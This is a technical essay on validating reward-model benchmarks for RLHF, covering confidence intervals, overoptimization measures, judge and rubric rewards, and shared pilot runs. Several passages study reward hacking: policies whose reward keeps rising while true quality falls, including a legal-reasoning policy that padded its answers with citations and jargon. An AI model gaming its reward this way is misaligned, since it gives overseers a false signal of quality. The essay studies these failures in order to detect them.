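### How many reward models a validation study needs

Fisher's transformation gives the margin of error for a correlation. It converts the correlation $r$ into a quantity $z$ whose error is roughly normal:

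$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

where $n$ is the number of reward models. Take 0.77, the highest correlation that Frick and colleagues report from their nine reward models. Here $z$ is 1.02 and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.22 to 1.82. Converting these limits back with $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ gives correlations from 0.22 to 0.95.

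With seventeen reward models and the same correlation, the standard error falls to $1/\sqrt{14}$, or 0.27. The interval for $z$ is then 0.50 to 1.54, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.46 and 0.91.

| Reward models | Standard error of $z$ | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.58 | −0.11 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| 17 | 0.27 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.63 to 0.86 |

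Testing a benchmark against nine reward models can show that it probably has some value, and seventeen can show that the value is real, but seventeen are still too few to show whether the benchmark is good enough to replace a pilot run. Comparing two benchmarks takes more reward models. If separate studies found correlations of 0.6 and 0.8, each study would need about 50 for the difference to be statistically significant. Fewer are enough when both benchmarks score the same reward models, because some of the chance variation then affects both correlations.

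These intervals are too narrow in practice. They are accurate only if researchers picked one measure in advance, whereas most studies try several and report the best. They also require that no single reward model dominates the result. For the seventeen reward models that Malik and colleagues used in PPO, the correlation of 0.72 has an interval of 0.37 to 0.89. Removing the worst reward model lowered the correlation to 0.21, well outside that interval. Researchers should therefore report the correlation with and without extreme cases, and separately for the strong candidates that a team would consider.

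Noise in the training runs also limits how well a benchmark can correlate with policy performance. The nine successful Tülu policies had averages within 1.2 points of each other, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.35, as the Tülu 2.5 results roughly suggest, three quarters of the variance among those policies is noise. Even a perfect benchmark would then reach a correlation of only about 0.5. Averaging three seeds per reward model would raise that maximum to about 0.7. A low correlation among good reward models is therefore weak evidence against a benchmark unless the study repeated its runs.

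### Measuring overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, propose judging a reward model by how far optimisation against it departs from true quality. They use best-of-N and fit the same curve as Gao and colleagues, $x(a - bx)$, where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence. One curve, $f$, describes selection by a trusted scorer, and the other, $g$, describes selection by the candidate. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the trusted one:

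$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Suppose the trusted curve is $x(0.30 - 0.05x)$, the candidate's is $x(0.25 - 0.10x)$, and $k$ is 2.4, about the value for 1,024 samples. The area under the trusted curve is 0.63 and the area between the two curves is 0.37, so $\gamma$ is 0.59. If the candidate's choices were as good as the trusted scorer's at every point, $\gamma$ would be 0.

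Kim and colleagues measured $\gamma$ for 14 reward models on 500 competition mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The measure predicted results well for both best-of-64 and PPO, with an $r^2$ above 0.7 for PPO (an $r^2$ of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84). The PPO result is better evidence than the best-of-64 result, because $\gamma$ itself comes from best-of-N curves.

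Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, one for each of 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. The researchers think this takes too much compute for a benchmark, so they looked for a test that gives similar results with less compute. They compared 16 designs on the same problems, changing only the answers and the scoring rule. The table shows five of them, with the $r^2$ between the test score and $\gamma$ for one of the two policies.

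| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 model without preference training | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from the same GPT-4 model | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 |

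The human solutions in RewardBench's mathematics test average 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's rewritten ones average 407. A reward model could score well by recognising the shorter style without checking the mathematics. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reaches a similar conclusion with another mathematics benchmark, which compares one right solution with many wrong ones.

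Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark to match $\gamma$ as closely as possible. One of their designs had an $r^2$ near 0.9 with $\gamma$ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83 with PPO results. They attribute this to Goodhart's law and recommend using $\gamma$ to check benchmarks rather than as a target. Their warning is sensible, but with only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance.

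They tested the approach on code and safety with nine reward models. It predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did in both domains, although the linear relationship for safety was not significant. They did not run PPO in either domain.

### The highest-scoring answers

Best-of-N uses only the top of a reward model's ranking. With 64 samples, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the policy's answers. A reward model can therefore misjudge answers in that top 1% and still lose little accuracy on a benchmark.

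Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, propose a test for this. Sort each prompt's answers by reward score, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality at position $u$, where 0 is the lowest-scoring answer and 1 the highest. The expected quality of best-of-N is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The weight $N u^{N-1}$ shifts towards the highest-scoring answers as $N$ grows, so the quality of best-of-N answers can start to decline only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. The test subtracts the average quality of all the answers from the average quality in a top band. If the result is negative, the answers that the reward model scores highest are worse on average than a randomly chosen answer, and the team should limit $N$.

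The researchers produced such a failure by showing a Tülu reward model answers to mathematics problems without the problems. The 1% of answers it scored highest were then correct 3 percentage points less often than average, compared with 5 points more often when it could see the problems. Best-of-N accuracy peaked at 4 samples and had fallen 6 points by 256.

On PPE's public data, Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models. Failures at the top were rare, and all occurred in code generation. The test predicted where a limit on $N$ would help about as well as rank accuracy did, so they present it as an addition to ranking measures. The test needs graded answers but no training. Because it depends only on ranks, it can't reveal the narrow score gaps that slow down PPO.

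*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proposes comparing the full distribution of the candidate's scores with that of a gold reward model during training, because differences among high-scoring answers don't show up in averages. This requires a gold model that the team trusts, and a team that had one would probably use it for training instead.

GRPO allows a simpler measure of score spread. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports the share of groups in which rewards differ. The paper notes that this measures how much the policy can learn from the reward, but not whether what it learns is useful.

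### Fresh prompts and the team's own answers

Malik and colleagues favour fresh human prompts, which they used for most of RewardBench 2. If a benchmark shares prompts with the tests used to validate it, the correlation may reflect familiarity with those prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* has this weakness because it tests the trained policies on the benchmark's own questions. Kim and colleagues built their benchmark from the same 500 problems they used in one policy test. But they also tested on translated Chinese college-entrance problems, and $\gamma$ still predicted the results.

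Fresh prompts guard against leaks, but no experiment described here isolates their effect on prediction. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and raised $r^2$ from 0.03 to 0.94 by improving only the answers. A team with a limited budget should look at the answers in its test before paying for new prompts.

Frick and colleagues describe a procedure a team can apply to its own policy if a program can check the answers. They sampled 32 answers to each of up to 500 prompts per test and dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, because these leave a reward model little to choose between. As the policy improves, more prompts will pass the 90% mark, so the team has to repeat the sampling for each new policy.

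Researchers disagree somewhat about where the answers should come from. The PPE procedure takes all the answers to a prompt from one model, as in training. Kim and colleagues found that taking rejected answers from a single model gave an $r^2$ of 0.50 or 0.68 with $\gamma$, compared with 0.82 for a random mix of models. But their single models were Gemma2-27B and Qwen1.5-7B, not the policies they were optimising, so they did not test a team's own policy as the source. Using both the policy's own answers and answers from a mix of models seems wise, since training soon moves a policy away from the answers it wrote at the start.

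### Tests for narrow uses

In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) doubts that general benchmarks can evaluate reward models at all. A reward model reflects its owner's policies on matters such as refusals and offensive language, so two organisations may have good reasons to score the same answer differently. Gehrmann also argues that reward-model researchers are repeating work from the older field of automatic metrics for translation and summarisation. In his citation analysis, fewer than 10% of the citations in either field went to the other.

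He ran two small experiments to show the drawbacks of the separation. In the first, he tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation items in M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, and came within a point of the best model on English-to-German. It scored only 59% on translations into English, compared with GPT-4o's 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. In the second experiment, language models judged whether a source article supported a summary. Their verdicts correlated with human judgements at 0.50 at most, compared with 0.59 for a model trained specifically for the task.

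These results support including a specialised metric as a baseline whenever one exists, which takes little effort. They don't show that such a metric would train a better policy, because Gehrmann didn't train any policies.

He also asks benchmark developers to measure whether the sizes of score gaps are meaningful, which fits the evidence on reward variance. He wants them to test reward models on individual answers instead of rankings of whole systems. This fits the PPE experiment, where accuracy on individual votes was the better predictor. Gehrmann says RewardBench 2 is closer to a test of system rankings, but this is debatable because the benchmark scores separate answers to each prompt.

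The best evidence for using a narrow test comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. For each of the 8,576 prompts in their benchmark, CARB, which covers ten cultures, a reward model must pick the one appropriate answer out of four. They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with GRPO against 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on separate multilingual tasks. CARB scores predicted the policies' results with an $r^2$ above 0.6, compared with below 0.1 for M-RewardBench scores.

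With seventeen reward models, an $r^2$ of 0.6, or a correlation of 0.77, has an interval from about 0.46 to 0.91. M-RewardBench's correlation could have been at most 0.32, which has an interval from −0.19 to 0.69. The intervals overlap, but both benchmarks scored the same reward models, which makes the comparison more precise than the overlap suggests. The result is promising, though it comes from the benchmark's own developers. Zhang and colleagues also needed three annotators to refine the prompts, so few teams could build a test of this size for one product.

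### Judges and rubrics used as rewards

An LLM judge that scores answers against a rubric needs the same checks as a scalar reward model but often doesn't get them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that research on rubric rewards consistently treats the judge as a fixed detail, usually a single model. The paper uses several judges for the reward and makes their disagreement part of the training signal.

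*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) validates judges by training policies with them. When the judge did not reason before giving its verdict, the policy's rewards from that judge kept rising while its scores from a stronger "gold-standard" judge began to fall. Testing the judge on fixed answers might not have revealed this. The method requires one training run per judge and a second judge good enough to be the standard. Because the second judge is also a language model, any habit that both judges reward will go unnoticed.

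When the correct answers are known, a team can check the reward against them throughout training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did this for legal reasoning, tracking the correlation between the reward and the correctness of the policy's answers. The correlation stayed near zero while the reward rose. On 320 held-out examples, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points as the policy wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller held-out set had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. The policy had barely moved in KL by then, so a team relying on KL to detect trouble would have missed the drop.

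A rubric and its judge can also fail separately. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer in 98 to 99% of pairs when it had the user's criteria, but in no more than 76% in any domain without them. Its difficulty there was in finding the criteria rather than applying them, though applying them was easy because the same model had written the answers from those criteria. A team can test its own rubric by asking people to grade a few hundred answers with it and a few hundred without it. A better judge won't help if people who follow the rubric prefer answers they would otherwise reject.

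Combining verifiable and rubric rewards may reduce the need to trust either. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. A team can also check the judge easily by having it grade the closed problems and comparing its verdicts with the verification program's.

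### Shared pilot runs

No single group has trained enough policies to test predictors properly, but researchers can pool results if they publish them. Gui and colleagues, for example, tested their measure on answers, correctness labels and reward scores that the PPE team had released, so they did not have to generate their own. Trained policies are much more expensive to reproduce than answers, so sharing them would save more.

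A useful release would include the reward models a team rejected as well as the one it chose. It would give each policy's answers, KL and test scores at several checkpoints, so that others could check a new predictor against the outcomes. Several groups could share the work of training the policies. At Tülu 3's rate, 50 PPO runs take about 22,400 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as the final reinforcement learning run of its 405-billion-parameter model.

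Researchers would need to calculate a separate correlation for each policy, because different policies may rank the same reward models differently. They would then convert each correlation to Fisher's $z$ and average the results, weighting each by $n-3$, where $n$ is the number of reward models tested with that policy. Four policies with nine reward models each would give about the same precision as one study with 27 reward models, if the true correlation is similar for all four policies.

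### What a small team and a large laboratory can do

Validating a benchmark with seventeen PPO runs takes about 950 node-hours at Tülu 3's rate, more than the 726 in the pilot plan for five candidates. A small team that chooses a reward model once a year is better off running the pilots. A large laboratory that trains new policies every few months has a better case for validation, because it can use the benchmark many times and already produces many of the runs it needs.

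| Proposal | Small team | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark validated against trained policies | Use published ones, after checking how many reward models support the claim | Validate on its own policies, with repeated seeds |
| Fresh human prompts | Hold back a few hundred real user requests | Collect and label a new set regularly |
| Tests from its own policy and prompts | Make this the first purchase | Repeat for each new policy |
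| Score spread and overoptimization | Reuse the answers sampled for best-of-N | Measure full curves with about 1,000 samples per prompt |
| Shared pilot runs | Publish the few it has | Publish complete sets, including failures |
| Narrow tests | Borrow one, or build one for its product | Build one for each important domain and language |
| Judge and rubric validation | Add a second judge and some human grades | Train a policy with each candidate judge |

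Tests built from the team's own policy are the best value for money for a small team, though the evidence for them is mixed. They reuse answers that the team needs for best-of-N anyway, and they can reveal a candidate reward model that fails on the team's prompts. The full $\gamma$ measurement is less practical because it requires 512,000 answers, about 1.7 times as many as the policy writes in one of Tülu 3's PPO runs, although the team has to generate them only once for all its candidates.

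A laboratory's main obstacle to sharing is competition. Its pilot results could reveal how it trains its models, and its best reward models may be too closely tied to its internal policies to publish. It could still release benchmark scores and policy results under neutral labels such as "reward model A". Others could then test whether an existing benchmark predicts training results, but they would need the reward models themselves to test a new one.
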